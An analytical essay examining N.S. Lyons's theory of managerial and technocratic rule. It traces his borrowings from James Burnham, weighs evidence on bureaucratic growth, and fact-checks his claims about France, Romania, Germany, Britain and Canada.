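# N.S. Lyons on managerial rule, technocracy and self-government

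## Who is N.S. Lyons, and what did he take from James Burnham?

N.S. Lyons is the pen name of Nathan Levine, an American essayist and China analyst who until June 2025 wrote The Upheaval, a newsletter with more than 50,000 subscribers. His central claim is that Western countries and China are both ruled by managers, people who run large organisations and justify their authority by their expertise. He calls this order a managerial regime and thinks it is incompatible with self-government, meaning the ability and willingness of a people to make their own decisions and organise their own affairs. He took much of his vocabulary and a good part of his theory from *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), by the American philosopher James Burnham.

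### Lyons's public work

Lyons set out his argument most fully in "The China Convergence", an essay he published in August 2023. It runs to over 29,000 words, according to Salvo's *A Tyranny of Managers*, which summarises it for readers put off by the length and mentions that Ross Douthat had linked to it in the New York Times. In *Announcements November 2024*, Lyons (2024) told his subscribers that he was turning the essay into a book and that several publishers had the proposal.

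The next year he took the argument to audiences outside the newsletter. On 3 May 2025 he spoke at the Civitas Canada conference in Ottawa on "Managerial Bureaucracy's Threat to Democracy and Humanity". On 6 June the New York Times ran an essay under his real name. Lyons told his subscribers that he had tried in it to gently explain the managerial regime to the paper's liberal readers. Eight days later he announced that he was pausing the newsletter and "going in".

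UnHerd, a British online magazine that had published Lyons before, reported that he was joining the US State Department in a senior policy role to help rework American international strategy. It also reported that he had a contract with Basic Books. The book had not yet come out. Joining the department is an odd move for a critic of bureaucracy, and Lyons seems to have thought so too. He wrote that his vocation was to be a writer and "certainly not" a bureaucratic insider, but that there would be no later chance of reform.

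### Burnham's argument

Burnham taught philosophy at New York University and was a follower of Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik leader, in the second half of the 1930s. He broke with Marxism in 1940 and wrote *The Managerial Revolution* almost at once. Byrne (2025), in the biography *James Burnham*, calls the book partly a "neo-Trotskyite treatise". Trotsky had argued that a privileged bureaucracy ruled the Soviet Union, and he expected the workers to remove it eventually. Burnham still agreed that the bureaucracy ruled, but he no longer expected the workers to remove it. He thought rule by officials and managers was the next stage of history everywhere.

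*The Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941) begins by defining a ruling class as a group that controls access to the instruments of production (factories, mines, railways) and takes a preferential share of what they produce. Early capitalists did both, since the typical owner ran his own works. Large-scale industry separated the two, because co-ordinating thousands of tasks became a specialised job that few owners could do, while the owning families withdrew from running their firms. Shares passed to people whose only real right was to a dividend.

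Burnham relied for evidence on *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's study of the two hundred largest American corporations outside banking. By his account of their figures, management controlled 65% of these companies in 1929, with 80% of the group's total assets, but owned only a small part of the stock. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control.

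Burnham thought the phrase was muddled. If a man cannot keep strangers out of a house, he does not own it, whatever the deed says. In the same way, people who decide how a factory runs and who may use it are its owners in any sense that matters to a historian. Burnham argued that the real separation was between power and income. Financiers still received the largest rewards as their control of production weakened, while managers were gaining control without those rewards. He believed that such a mismatch never lasts and that income ends up following control. He called this step "the mechanism of the managerial revolution". It is the least secure part of the argument, because he supports it mainly by analogy with the merchants and moneylenders who rose in the same way under the feudal lords.

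Burnham expected the state to take over the major industries. Managers would not own them privately but would control the state, which would in effect be their property. He thought the transition had begun with the First World War and would take about fifty years, perhaps less.

Burnham argued that socialism would not follow because workers had no base like that of the merchants, who had built up control over trade and production for centuries before they needed political power. Some Marxists hoped trade unions would supply such a base, but unions bargain within capitalism and do not give their members control of anything. Burnham also pointed to Russia, where a Marxist party had won power and a classless society had not followed.

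Burnham warned repeatedly that the "struggle for power" was a metaphor, that managers had never met to plan a takeover, and that the intellectuals who wrote their ideologies sincerely believed they were speaking for humanity. He counted Stalinism and Nazism among these ideologies, and the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of federal intervention in the economy, as a more primitive one. He expected elected legislatures to lose power to executive agencies as the managers rose. But as Byrne explains, he also expected more democratic managerial societies to replace the totalitarian ones, because frightened subjects do not give planners the information they need.

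### Who counts as a manager

Burnham used "manager" much more narrowly than everyday speech, in which it means anyone with staff or a budget. In his example of an imaginary car company, the managers are the operating executives, plant superintendents and production heads who bring together materials, machines and labour to make cars. He excluded bankers, shareholders and the officials he called "finance-executives", who set prices, arrange loans and look after profits, even though these officials are usually better paid and more famous than the managers. In government, he counted administrators, commissioners and bureau heads as managers.

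Burnham also excluded scientists and engineers from the managerial class, calling them "merely highly skilled workers". Managerial rule in his theory therefore differs from technocracy, which is rule by people who claim the right to govern because of their technical or scientific expertise. Burnham's manager may be an expert, but his power comes from directing the work. Burnham listed "technocracy" as one of the minor American ideologies that happened to favour managers.

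Lyons defines the managerial class far more broadly than Burnham did, including administrators, executives, consultants, academics and other credentialed professionals, with a managerial elite at the top. In an extract from "The China Convergence" published by UnHerd on 9 August 2023, Lyons (2023) described the class's members as "bound together by a shared self-interest" in bigger organisations and more managers. He included banks in the "managerial economy", though Burnham had portrayed bankers as the losers. Lyons's managerial class also shares a creed he calls managerialism, which holds that people with enough technique can understand and control society and human beings from above, like machines. Because this creed is about expertise, it leaves little distinction between managerial rule and technocracy, and Lyons treats "technocratic-managerial governance" as one thing.

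This class looks less like Burnham's than like the one George Orwell described in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*, a critical essay of May 1946. Orwell's "managerial" class includes teachers, journalists, broadcasters and professional politicians, people who feel cramped and want more power and prestige. Lyons cites Orwell as an ally and mistakenly quotes a passage about capitalism disappearing without socialism replacing it as something Orwell "prophesied in 1945". The passage is Orwell's summary of Burnham's thesis, which Orwell spent much of the essay attacking. Orwell found the theory plausible as an account of the recent past and borrowed from it for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but he thought that a huge slave empire of the kind Burnham seemed to foresee either would not be established or would not endure.

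### Samuel Francis and Christopher Lasch

Burnham's 1941 book describes rulers and masses but hardly any organised opposition. Samuel Francis, an American columnist who became Burnham's most energetic interpreter on the right, added one. According to Crisis Magazine's *Class Power, Again*, Francis set the new elite against "Middle American Radicals", people attached to economic nationalism, national sovereignty and their own cultural identity. He also used the Italian sociologist Vilfredo Pareto's idea that ruling minorities replace one another in a "circulation of elites" to retell American history. In his version, the old business elite lost to the New Deal. A remnant stayed in opposition, and much of the rest, tied to corporate capitalism, joined the new elite. Private corporations could therefore be part of the managerial class without the nationalisation that Burnham expected.

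Francis is an awkward influence to claim. Julius Krein writes in *James Burnham's Managerial Elite* (American Affairs, 2017) that Francis "discredited himself with malignant statements on race", though Krein thinks the core of Francis's reading of Burnham has nothing to do with race.

The historian Christopher Lasch began as a critic of American liberalism. He returned to that criticism in *The True and Only Heaven* (1991), this time with a prescription, according to The New York Review of Books. Michael Lind writes in Tablet that Lasch and Burnham have both found new readers since their deaths, on the left and the right, among people dissatisfied with the usual partisan accounts of American politics. In the UnHerd extract, Lyons credits Burnham and Orwell by name but does not mention Lasch or Francis.

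### The failed predictions

Burnham's forecasts about the Second World War went wrong almost immediately. Orwell listed them: Germany would win, Germany and Japan would survive as the centres of great super-states, Germany would not attack the Soviet Union before defeating Britain, and the Soviet Union would lose and break apart. By the winter of 1944–45, Burnham instead thought the Soviet Union was close to conquering all of Eurasia. Orwell noticed that each forecast extended whatever was happening when Burnham wrote it. He attributed this to "power worship", which makes the winning side look invincible.

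The French political thinker Raymond Aron objected as early as 1943 to the book's fatalism and its prediction that Nazi rule would outlast the war. Writing in the Claremont Review of Books (*Flawed Prophet*), Mahoney connects this with a more general complaint Aron made in 1965. Aron wrote that politics includes a search for legitimate authority as well as a struggle for power, and that "anyone who sees nothing but this aspect is a false realist". The complaint also applies to Lyons wherever he explains officials' actions by class interest alone, since people sometimes accept an expert's authority because they think the expert has earned it.

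In *James Burnham Got Almost Everything Wrong*, Hanania (2024) criticizes Burnham's modern admirers. He says they reason that Burnham must have understood the modern world because he wrote about managers and there are now a great many of them. They overlook how confidently Burnham predicted things that never happened.

Burnham's military errors weaken Lyons's argument little, if at all. The claim that managers gain power inside large organisations does not depend on who won at Stalingrad, and Orwell himself said the mistakes did not disprove the theory. The economic errors do more damage. Burnham held that mass unemployment could not end without abolishing capitalist property, and the American post-war boom refuted him within a few years. He also expected the state to own the major industries by the 1960s, but in the United States it never came close to doing so.

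Even Burnham's model cases were doubtful. Byrne records that Dwight Macdonald, a fellow former Trotskyist, complained that the book named only one actual manager, and that the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy pointed out that German industrialists' profits had recovered under Hitler to pre-Depression levels or higher. Where managers did gain power after the war, owners later took some of it back. *The Organisational Revolution*, an economist's history of the managerial class, dates that reversal to about 1980, when a coalition of financiers and people living on investment income became dominant.

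Burnham thought state ownership would turn managers' control of production into class rule. In *James Burnham's managerialism eighty years later* (2024), the economist Branko Milanovic argues that a managerial society in Burnham's sense exists only where the state owns most of the means of production. He adds that American owners still defend their property and control the government, and concludes that Lyons has either misunderstood Burnham or misappropriated him. Some defenders argue that China proves Burnham right, and The Dish's *A Forgotten Founder Of American Conservatism* (2014) quotes the conservative writer Daniel McCarthy making this case. Milanovic rejects it because private firms account for most of China's output, investment and employment.

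He is right about the 1941 book. Lyons cannot borrow its conclusion that managers are the ruling class after dropping the nationalised economy that was supposed to make them one. He needs another explanation of why a bank executive, a civil servant and a professor would act as a single class, and he offers their common interest in creating more work for managers. He needs separate evidence for that explanation and cannot rely on Burnham's authority.

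Burnham's later writing suits Lyons better. Krein notes that Burnham came to think *The Managerial Revolution* contained too many "remnants of Marxism". By 1959 he was writing about a narrower problem, in which permanent civil servants capture the political appointees meant to direct them and the bureaucracy challenges Congress and the president for supremacy. Mahoney sees this as an early diagnosis of what people now call the deep state. This later argument doesn't depend on state ownership or a fifty-year timetable, and one can check it agency by agency.

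Orwell's warning about treating a trend as irresistible applies to Lyons, at least in 2023, when he wrote that the grip of the "managerial machine" "will only continue to tighten" as technology improves. Two years later he praised the speed of Donald Trump's attack on "the permanent managerial state in Washington". Between January and June 2025, the federal government cut only 59,000 jobs from a workforce of around three million. But Lyons took a government post because he thought the trend could still be reversed, which Burnham in 1941 would have considered impossible.

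## How does Lyons say managers gain and keep power?

Lyons argues that managers gain power because each layer of management creates work for another, a cycle he calls the managerial doom loop. His theory starts from incentives, whereas Burnham's relied on state ownership of industry.

### The managerial doom loop

Lyons set out the loop in June 2024, in a response to the scholar Nathan Pinkoski that he later published in The Upheaval. An organisation grows, and its size brings complexity and waste that seem to call for managers. These managers have a reason to want further growth, because a bigger and more complicated organisation gives managers as a group more power and resources. They find reasons for their departments to take over new functions. Those functions need managers too, and training them takes still more managers.

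In the Ottawa speech that became The Upheaval's *Managerial Bureaucracy’s Threat to Democracy and Humanity* (2025), Lyons added that managers gain even when their organisation becomes less efficient, because inefficiency gives them more to manage. He also argued that managers, rather than the official or elected leaders, control what the organisation does in the end.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. A licensing office has four managers and 40 caseworkers, who each decide 500 applications a year. The managers introduce a monthly report on every caseworker's decisions. Writing the reports takes a tenth of the caseworkers' time, so the office needs 45 of them to decide the same 20,000 applications, and it hires two compliance managers to read the reports. The compliance managers find that caseworkers apply the rules inconsistently, so they introduce training and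 a second check on each file, which reduce each caseworker's output by another 50 decisions a year. The office now needs 50 caseworkers and two more managers to run the training and checks. It has twice as many managers as before and still decides 20,000 applications a year.

This is a doom loop only if the extra work isn't worth its cost. If the reports and checks prevent many wrong decisions, applicants get something for their money.

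Parkinson (1955) gave the classic satirical account of this kind of growth in *Parkinson's Law*, an essay for The Economist. He imagined a British civil servant called A who feels overworked. A could split the job with a colleague, but the colleague would become a rival for promotion. So he asks for two subordinates, C and D, because one alone would be almost his equal. When they complain of overwork too, each gets two assistants. Seven people now do what one did, and they keep one another busy by passing around drafts of a reply. A works late and ends up sending the same reply he would have written by himself.

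Parkinson, a historian, took his main evidence from the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy:

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

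The Admiralty went from about 14 officials per thousand sailors to about 36. This is worse than the imaginary licensing office, where the workload at least stayed level. Parkinson considered whether the navy needed more officials because submarines and aircraft had made it more technical. He answered that the dockyards, where the technical staff worked, had added officials only about half as fast as Whitehall. He found the same pattern at the Colonial Office, whose staff rose from 372 in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, by which time colonies were leaving the empire.

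Parkinson then turned these figures into a mock-scientific law, under which departments grow by between 5.17% and 6.56% a year however much work they have. A few weeks later an MP asked the Chancellor, R. A. Butler, what he meant to do about it. Parkinson had picked two departments that grew, but Butler replied that the non-industrial civil service had shrunk by some 50,000 since October 1951 (Hansard 1955).

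Parkinson's explanation is more complete than Lyons's in one respect, because it gives an official a personal motive for wanting subordinates, who help him get promoted. Lyons says that managers gain as a group, but an individual manager gains little when managers in general grow stronger, and may be happy to see a rival department cut.

Parkinson's officials, however, never acquire any power. The management book *Humanocracy* (2026) comes closer to what Lyons has in mind. In its account, inventors and engineers run a start-up, and power shifts to controllers, accountants and analysts as the firm grows. Staff numbers can't show this shift. One would have to look at who wins when an organisation's managers and leaders disagree.

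### From one organisation to a whole society

Lyons thinks the loop works the same way for a country or a civilisation. Once managers have filled one sector, they look for areas that nobody manages yet. They can also create new areas to manage by persuading people that something a family, a church or a neighbourhood used to do for itself is a problem for professionals. He gives diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as an example and calls the "woke" movement behind them "a massive jobs program" for managers.

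In his response to Pinkoski, Lyons added a second motive, which is that managers want to dissolve churches, guilds and families because these compete with them for people's loyalty. He believes this drive went global after 1989, when the Soviet collapse left Western managers without a serious competitor and they began to speak of global problems that needed "global governance".

The loop is harder to accept for a whole society than for a single organisation, where the people who want more managers often control the hiring budget. A society has no single hiring budget. Legislators, customers or donors have to fund each new function, and they can refuse. For the loop to work across a society, managers must either control these people or offer them something they want.

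### Has management grown as he says?

Lyons told his Ottawa audience that employment graphs for any sector over the last half century would show "an exponential explosion of administrative positions". He named education, health care and the military but gave no figures for them. In the transcript published by The Upheaval, his statistics were about Canada, where he said one in four people now works for the government.

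Taken literally, the claim that one in four Canadians works for the government is wrong. Canada has about 41 million people, including children and pensioners, and a quarter of them would be roughly half of everyone with a job. Lyons presumably meant one in four workers, which is much closer if "government" covers the entire public sector. But the public sector includes nurses and teachers as well as administrators, so a country with public hospitals will have more government workers than one with private hospitals, but not necessarily more managers. Lyons also said that the public sector accounts for 40 to 60% of Canadian GDP, depending on the method. Figures in that range include pensions and benefits, which households decide how to spend.

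Porter (1980) wrote in *Parkinson's Law revisited* that the US federal government grew from about 1,000 employees in 1790 to over 150,000 civilians in 1891, nearly ten times as fast as the population. By 1979 the executive branch had over 2.8 million civil servants. At that point, the growth could well have looked like a doom loop.

Then the growth stopped. The federal workforce was around three million in 2025, although the population had risen by about half since 1979. If the workforce had grown at Parkinson's lowest rate, it would have reached about 28 million. A defender of Lyons can reply that this count leaves out contractors and groups that live on federal grants, and that managers may have become a larger share of the same total. Both are reasonable replies, but neither justifies the claim that every sector shows exponential growth.

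Size by itself also does not make an organisation much more top-heavy. O'Reilly's *Escaping the Management Tax*, an excerpt from a business book, compares a firm of ten workers and one boss with a firm of 100,000 workers. If every boss in the larger firm also supervises ten people, it needs 10,000 supervisors, 1,000 managers above them, and then 100, 10 and 1. That makes 11,111 managers, or about one for every nine workers. This is only slightly more than the small firm's one for every ten workers, and adding layers can never push the ratio past one for every nine, although the excerpt treats management as a cost that rises with size. For managers to multiply much faster than workers, each must supervise fewer people, or the organisation must hire administrators who supervise nobody, as the imaginary licensing office did.

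Organisations also add managers because somebody has to co-ordinate the work. A study of young firms summarised by UCLA Anderson Review found that only 15% added a managerial level in 12 years, and that a firm with eight employees was twice as likely to do so in a given year as a firm with two. The owners seem to have hired managers when they had enough people to manage. But these firms were tiny, with a median of four employees after ten years, so the finding may not apply to a ministry or a university.

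War is another reason. Porter linked it to the growth of American government, and Lyons mentions the "bureaucratic explosions" of the two world wars.

Regulation also creates administrative jobs, since a bank that must screen its customers has to employ people to do it. Pinkoski's history describes how the US government, after the attacks of September 2001, used the financial system to isolate terrorist groups and later entire countries. Responding in The Upheaval, Lyons accepts this history but warns that looking for causes in the decisions of bankers and security officials may get "causality backwards", because the spread of managerialism explains those decisions. This makes his theory very hard to test, because no evidence could favor a rival explanation if every political decision that creates administrators counts as an effect of managerialism.

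In Ottawa, Lyons conceded a larger role to public demand, saying that people in the West had not only allowed bureaucratic control over their lives but "practically demanded it". To the extent that this is true, voters are getting the administrators they asked for, and the loop explains less of how managers gain and keep power.

Organisations also cut managers. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, reported by Fortune, 41% of employees said that their organisations had trimmed management layers. The figure is based on employees' impressions rather than payroll records, but managers who really controlled their organisations would presumably have prevented such cuts. Nearly half of the executives who took over the work now doubt that they can fulfil their responsibilities, which suggests that at least some of the departed managers had been doing useful work.

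### The beliefs that justify managerial power

Lyons thinks managers keep their power partly through a shared set of beliefs that makes their expansion look like moral progress. He listed six beliefs in Ottawa, while "The China Convergence" lists seven, according to Salvo's summary.

| Belief in the 2025 speech | What it holds | In "The China Convergence" (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Technocratic scientism | Society and human nature follow scientific laws, so those who know the science should manage them | The same |
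| Hedonistic materialism | This world is all there is, and satisfying enough material and psychological needs makes people completely happy | The same |
| Utopian progressivism | Knowledge can produce a perfect society, history moves towards it, and going back is immoral | "Utopianism": good management can produce a perfect society |
| Liberationism | Inherited rules, customs and communities hold people back, and society must free them | The same |
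| Cosmopolitan universalism | People are interchangeable, and one best system suits them everywhere | The same |
| Abstraction and dematerialisation | The world should conform to theory, and a world of data is easier to control | Attachment to real places and things should give way to a virtual or intellectual reality |
| (not listed) | No evil is a permanent part of human life, and every evil is a problem to solve | "Meliorism" |

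The lists differ less than their lengths suggest. Meliorism no longer has its own entry, but Lyons still said in the speech that managers take any misery as a sign that experts have too little control. Utopianism now includes a theory of history, which lets managers dismiss their opponents as backward as well as mistaken.

Lyons says it "just so happens" that all these beliefs benefit the people who hold them. Scientism makes technical knowledge a qualification for governing. Liberationism discredits the families and churches that might do a job without managers, and universalism lets one office impose one rule on everybody. Hedonistic materialism prepares people to accept management in return for comfort and safety, a bargain he described in "The China Convergence". The beliefs also make managers feel morally superior to the working class. For this last point Lyons drew on Christopher Lasch's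 *The Revolt of the Elites* (1995), which he read as describing professionals who had become a new priesthood.

None of this shows that the beliefs are false, or that people hold them because they are useful. Doctors, for example, benefit from the belief that medicine works, but they also have good evidence for it. Lyons says that managers may hold these beliefs subconsciously, so a manager's denial that he wants a perfect society doesn't count as evidence against Lyons's account.

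A better test would be whether managers' beliefs change when their interests do. Englander and Kaufman describe such a case in American corporations. Executives had worked in teams and professed a technocratic creed that they balanced the demands of everyone with a stake in the firm. In the 1990s stock options turned them into a special class of shareholders, and they discarded the creed. This supports Lyons's view that managers' beliefs follow their interests. But it counts against his idea of a single managerial class with a single ideology, since civil servants and university administrators had no stock options and no such reason to change their minds.

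### "The China Convergence"

In "The China Convergence" Lyons applies the theory to both the United States and China. He accepts that their rivalry is real and could lead to war, but argues that the two countries are becoming more alike in how they govern.

Lyons traces both systems to the Industrial Revolution, when mass organisations first needed professional managers. He also links them through John Dewey, the American philosopher and educational reformer, who began a long lecture tour of China in 1919. Reformers who wanted to break with Chinese tradition received Dewey as a "second Confucius". Chen Duxiu, who co-founded the Chinese Communist Party in 1921, said Dewey embodied the spirit of their movement.

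That shows Dewey was popular, but it is weak evidence that he influenced how China came to be ruled. The Communist International had far more influence on how the party was organised. It is also hard to trace rule by experts back to Dewey, because he warned in the 1920s that a class of experts would develop private interests of its own.

Lyons calls the Chinese system hard managerialism and the Western one soft. According to *Lyons on the Managerial Regime*, a mostly admiring review in The American Conservative, China's state openly uses force "to coerce stability and obedience", while in the West nominally private bodies keep control mostly by controlling what people hear. Lyons thinks a Western human resources department or communications office can act as a "party cell" that watches for dissent and spreads the approved view, even though nobody set it up to do this. The two systems also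 differ in their beliefs. According to Salvo, Lyons sees China as replacing hedonism and cosmopolitanism with collectivism and sacrifice for the whole.

Lyons argues that China and the West are each becoming more like the other. Western managers cannot deliver the perfect society they promise, so they turn to coercion as things go wrong, while China's leaders want a population that polices itself. Lyons's first example in the UnHerd extract is Fengqiao, a township that Mao praised in the 1960s because its residents had dealt with supposed reactionaries without waiting for the party to round them up. Xi Jinping has revived the model with digital surveillance and social credit. Lyons's main Western parallel is "debanking", the closing of accounts for political reasons. In 2023 the British bank Coutts dropped the politician Nigel Farage after noting that his views were "at odds with our position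 as an inclusive organisation".

The Farage case also shows how much the two systems still differ. Farage obtained the bank's internal documents and published its reasons for closing his account, after which the bank apologised and senior officials resigned. Lyons calls this outcome an exception and says such closures have become routine. Even so, a Chinese dissident would probably not get the same result.

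China has been moving away from rule by experts. Reformist economists greatly influenced policy in the early 2000s, but Leonard (2024), in *Sunset of the Economists*, reports that China's leaders have since sidelined them in favour of national security. *China's Age of Counterreform* (2024) describes a return to "personalistic one-man rule" and to Maoist methods of government. Mao disliked bureaucrats too, and called them "conceited" (*In Praise of Bureaucracy*). Lyons says that power in the West lies with faceless bureaucracies and not with any "dictatorial executive". If China now has such an executive, the two systems differ on the point he considers most important. He could reply that security officials are also managers, but that definition would cover almost any official.

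The American Conservative's reviewer, who shares most of Lyons's politics, objects instead that Lyons underplays left-wing ideology, which the reviewer thinks drives American managers but no longer guides the Chinese government. If he is right, managerialism is a technique that regimes with opposite aims can use, and the two countries could share it without converging.

### Power without a plotter

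Lyons says so many institutions act alike without anyone directing them because managers everywhere have the same interests and the same kind of personality. They therefore behave with "flock-like similarity". The American Conservative's reviewer compares them to a turning school of fish.

In *Marxing America Great Again*, Christopher Ford (2026), a former US assistant secretary of state, quotes Lyons under his real name among the right-wing writers who say that an educated elite has captured American institutions. Ford calls their theories "all quite Marxist" and the writers "deeply unoriginal".

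Ford's main comparison is with two left-wing accounts from the 1970s. In 1977 Barbara and John Ehrenreich described a "professional-managerial class" of salaried mental workers who owned no factories and wanted experts to reorganise society. They dated its rise to the Progressive Era, when Lyons also sees managerialism taking off. The sociologist Alvin Gouldner wrote of a "New Class" whose capital was education and culture. He thought its ideology of professionalism was an implicit claim to technical and moral superiority, which is very close to what Lyons says about managers' beliefs.

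Capitalists matter much more in the Ehrenreichs' account than in Lyons's. In their view, the new class helped keep capitalist society going even though it resented the owners. Owners are almost absent from Lyons's account, which is the gap Milanovic found in Lyons's use of Burnham.

Ford takes no position on whether the theories are true, and Marxist origins would not make them false. He is less fair to Lyons when he says that they amount to "a conspiracy by educated elites", because Lyons describes no plot. But that makes the comparison with Marx stronger, since Marx's capitalists don't conspire either and act alike because they are in the same position.

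Lyons does not always keep to this account. In a passage quoted by Salvo, he writes that the managerial regime "quickly intuited" that woke ideology would be useful and picked it up as a hammer. A regime without a centre cannot intuit anything, so the claim would have to be about particular people, such as a human resources director who supports a new programme because it will enlarge his department. A researcher could check whether such directors exist and whether they usually get their way.

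Ford also applies the theory to the people who hold it. Many of the right's critics of the elite have elite degrees, and he suggests that Gouldner would have seen them as one side in a "civil war within the New Class". Lyons was a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, before he went to the State Department. If class interest explains credentialed people's views of managers, it should help explain his views too.

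## Why does Lyons think expert rule is incompatible with self-government?

Lyons thinks expert rule is incompatible with self-government because voters can no longer tell the managers what to do. If they could, a country could have far too many managers and still govern itself. He gives three reasons for the loss of control: voters cannot remove the people who hold power, managers cannot tolerate the unpredictability of democracy, and management takes over the work of families, churches and local associations, so people lose the habit of running their own affairs. He usually does not separate these reasons, though any one could be true without the other two.

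### Officials whom voters cannot remove

In April 2024 the US Office of Personnel Management, which writes the rules for federal employment, gave 2.2 million civil servants new protection against dismissal. It did so to block the return of Schedule F, a job category that Donald Trump created in October 2020 to make officials in policy posts easier to fire, and that Joe Biden abolished three months later.

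In *'Democracy' Means Never Having to Hear 'You're Fired!'*, Lyons (2024) argues that agency officials make most of the decisions in American government, because Congress passes vague laws and lets agencies work out what they mean. The president is the only elected person in charge of these officials. If he can't dismiss them, they can ignore his orders, and citizens can't change what they do by voting.

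Officials sometimes ignore presidents. City Journal noted in 2024 that Trump's diplomats and generals had admitted to "playing shell games" to hide the number and location of American troops from him. Whatever the merits of Trump's policy, voters had not elected those officials to pursue a different one.

Defenders of expert administration answer that elected governments delegate power by law. Congress created the agencies, controls their budgets and can rewrite the statutes they apply. People harmed by a decision can sue, and a court can strike it down if the official went beyond the law or skipped a required procedure. Congress also passed the job protections, as Lyons mentions, so when a president can't fire an official, one elected branch is limiting another.

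Lyons also misread a defence of the civil service that he quoted. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, had said that a person's vote "should never affect your rightful access to government benefits and services". Lyons took him to mean that voting should never affect "the operation of the government". Raskin was making the narrower point that a pension office, for example, should pay a woman the same amount whether she voted for or against the president. An official whom the president can fire at will is less able to insist on that.

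The political scientists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum go further and present "personal rule" as the alternative to administration. A hostile reviewer of their work in the *Claremont Review of Books* replies that a slightly smaller bureaucracy with less discretion is hardly a step towards despotism. That is fair, but Lyons wants more than this. In *American Strong Gods* (2025), an essay on Trump's return to power, Lyons praised the president for asserting "direct, personal control" over the bureaucracy.

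Lyons could answer the defenders in two ways. He thinks a nonpartisan civil service is a myth, because officials share a class and an ideology and so don't notice their own politics. He also doubts that legal limits work. In *Why the Constitution Won't Save You*, Lyons (2024) called Americans' faith in the Constitution's power to protect their basic liberties "badly misplaced". Both replies have some force, but neither establishes his conclusion. If officials are biased, replacing them with the president's own choices makes the civil service more partisan. And if Congress has stopped supervising the agencies, voters can at least remove its members.

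### The cases in the Ottawa speech

Lyons opened his May 2025 Ottawa speech by citing countries where, he said, the authorities had gone beyond ignoring voters and begun to decide whom they could elect.

In France, he said, the most popular candidate of the most popular party could not run, "on legal grounds that are openly political". He meant Marine Le Pen of the National Rally. In March 2025 a court had sentenced her to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and banned her from running for five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Marine Le Pen eligible to run for president in 2027* (2026). The ban took effect at once, despite her appeal, so Lyons was right that she could not run.

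He was wrong about the grounds. The appeal court found that Le Pen had overseen years of misuse of European Parliament money, which her party spent on its own staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the court upheld the guilty verdicts against all 11 accused. Le Pen denied any crime but told the court that the party had made a "mistake". Judges choose how long a ban lasts and whether it applies during an appeal, and one can fairly object to their choices in 2025, but those choices don't make the conviction openly political.

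The same ruling, on 7 July 2026, allowed her to run in the election. The court cut the ban to 45 months and suspended 30 of them, and she had already served the other 15. It also ordered her to spend a year under house arrest with an electronic tag. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said this left her candidacy "legally possible, politically costly". She announced on the day of the ruling that she would run.

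Le Pen has since taken her case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal matters. It will examine her constitutional objections on 16 December 2026, according to RTL's *Procès des assistants parlementaires du RN* (2026), and it has said it may be able to rule by early April 2027, just before the first round. RTL's *Marine Le Pen est toujours inéligible* (2026) reports that a former senior judge maintains she remains ineligible until then, and that Le Pen has complained about him to the council that oversees the judiciary. Lyons is therefore partly right, because a few judges could still decide, weeks before the vote, whether a leading candidate may stand.

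His account of Romania leaves out more. He said that the authorities cancelled an election because the "wrong" outsider was about to win, and invented the foreign meddling they cited as the reason. Romania's Constitutional Court did annul the presidential election in December 2024, which is an extreme step in any democracy, and the electoral authorities kept the outsider, Călin Georgescu, off the next ballot. But Lyons didn't mention that Romanians would vote in the first round of the new election the day after he spoke.

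Lyons said the German state had "begun the process of banning" the right-wing party AfD. The day before, the domestic intelligence agency had classified the party as extremist, which could help a case for a ban. But only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, and only if the government or a chamber of parliament asks it to. Neither the government nor either chamber had asked.

Lyons said that British police arrest more than 12,000 people a year for "speech- and literal thought-crimes". Such figures count arrests rather than convictions, and the offences include threats and harassment as well as opinions, so the number doesn't show how many people the police arrested for dissent. He also mentioned a woman jailed for more than two years over one post "criticizing" the failure to stop illegal migration. He seems to have meant Lucy Connolly. Hours after the fatal stabbings of children in Southport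 in July 2024, she wrote that people could set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers for all she cared. She pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred. Even if her 31-month sentence was far too long, "criticizing" a policy failure is not an accurate description of her post.

Lyons's best example is from Canada, where Justin Trudeau's government used emergency powers in February 2022 to have banks freeze the accounts of people involved in the truckers' protests against pandemic rules, without a court order. A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably and had violated the protection against unreasonable searches. Lyons was right about the abuse, but a Canadian court condemned it. He later called Canada effectively "a one-party state", five days after the opposition Conservatives had won about 41% of the vote in a federal election.

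Lyons had made a similar leap a year before, in a speech to a National Conservatism conference in Brussels. In *The Right's Future Must be Parallel, and Counter-Revolutionary*, Lyons (2024) said that the rule of law no longer existed and pointed to the police who had come to shut the conference down. According to Magzter's *Should the Rise of National Conservatives Be a Concern*, a Belgian court and the country's liberal prime minister then reversed the local mayor's ban, and the police left.

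### Can managers tolerate an unpredictable democracy?

Lyons's second argument would hold even if voters could dismiss every official. In The Upheaval's transcript of the Ottawa speech, he describes democracy as something that rises from below, often messily, and at its best produces "spontaneous order". He says democracy needs a kind of trust that he compares to *wu wei*, the ancient Chinese ideal of letting things take their course. He thinks managers can't offer that trust because they see whatever they don't control as a danger.

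In *American Strong Gods*, Lyons writes that Western leaders after 1945 feared that mass politics would bring back fascism. They moved contested questions such as immigration from public debate to bureaucracies, courts and expert commissions. Lyons calls this "depoliticization", a term he takes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Lyons's chief example of the post-war attitude is the philosopher Karl Popper, who hoped for a "social technology" whose results could be tested.

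Popper is a poor target for Lyons's criticism because he defined democracy as a system in which people can get rid of their rulers without bloodshed, which Lyons says Americans cannot do with their officials. Lyons also takes Woodrow Wilson out of context when he says Wilson regarded the public as "a clumsy nuisance, a rustic handling delicate machinery". In his 1887 essay "The Study of Administration", Wilson used those words about public criticism of the daily details of government. He then called public criticism of broad policy "altogether indispensable".

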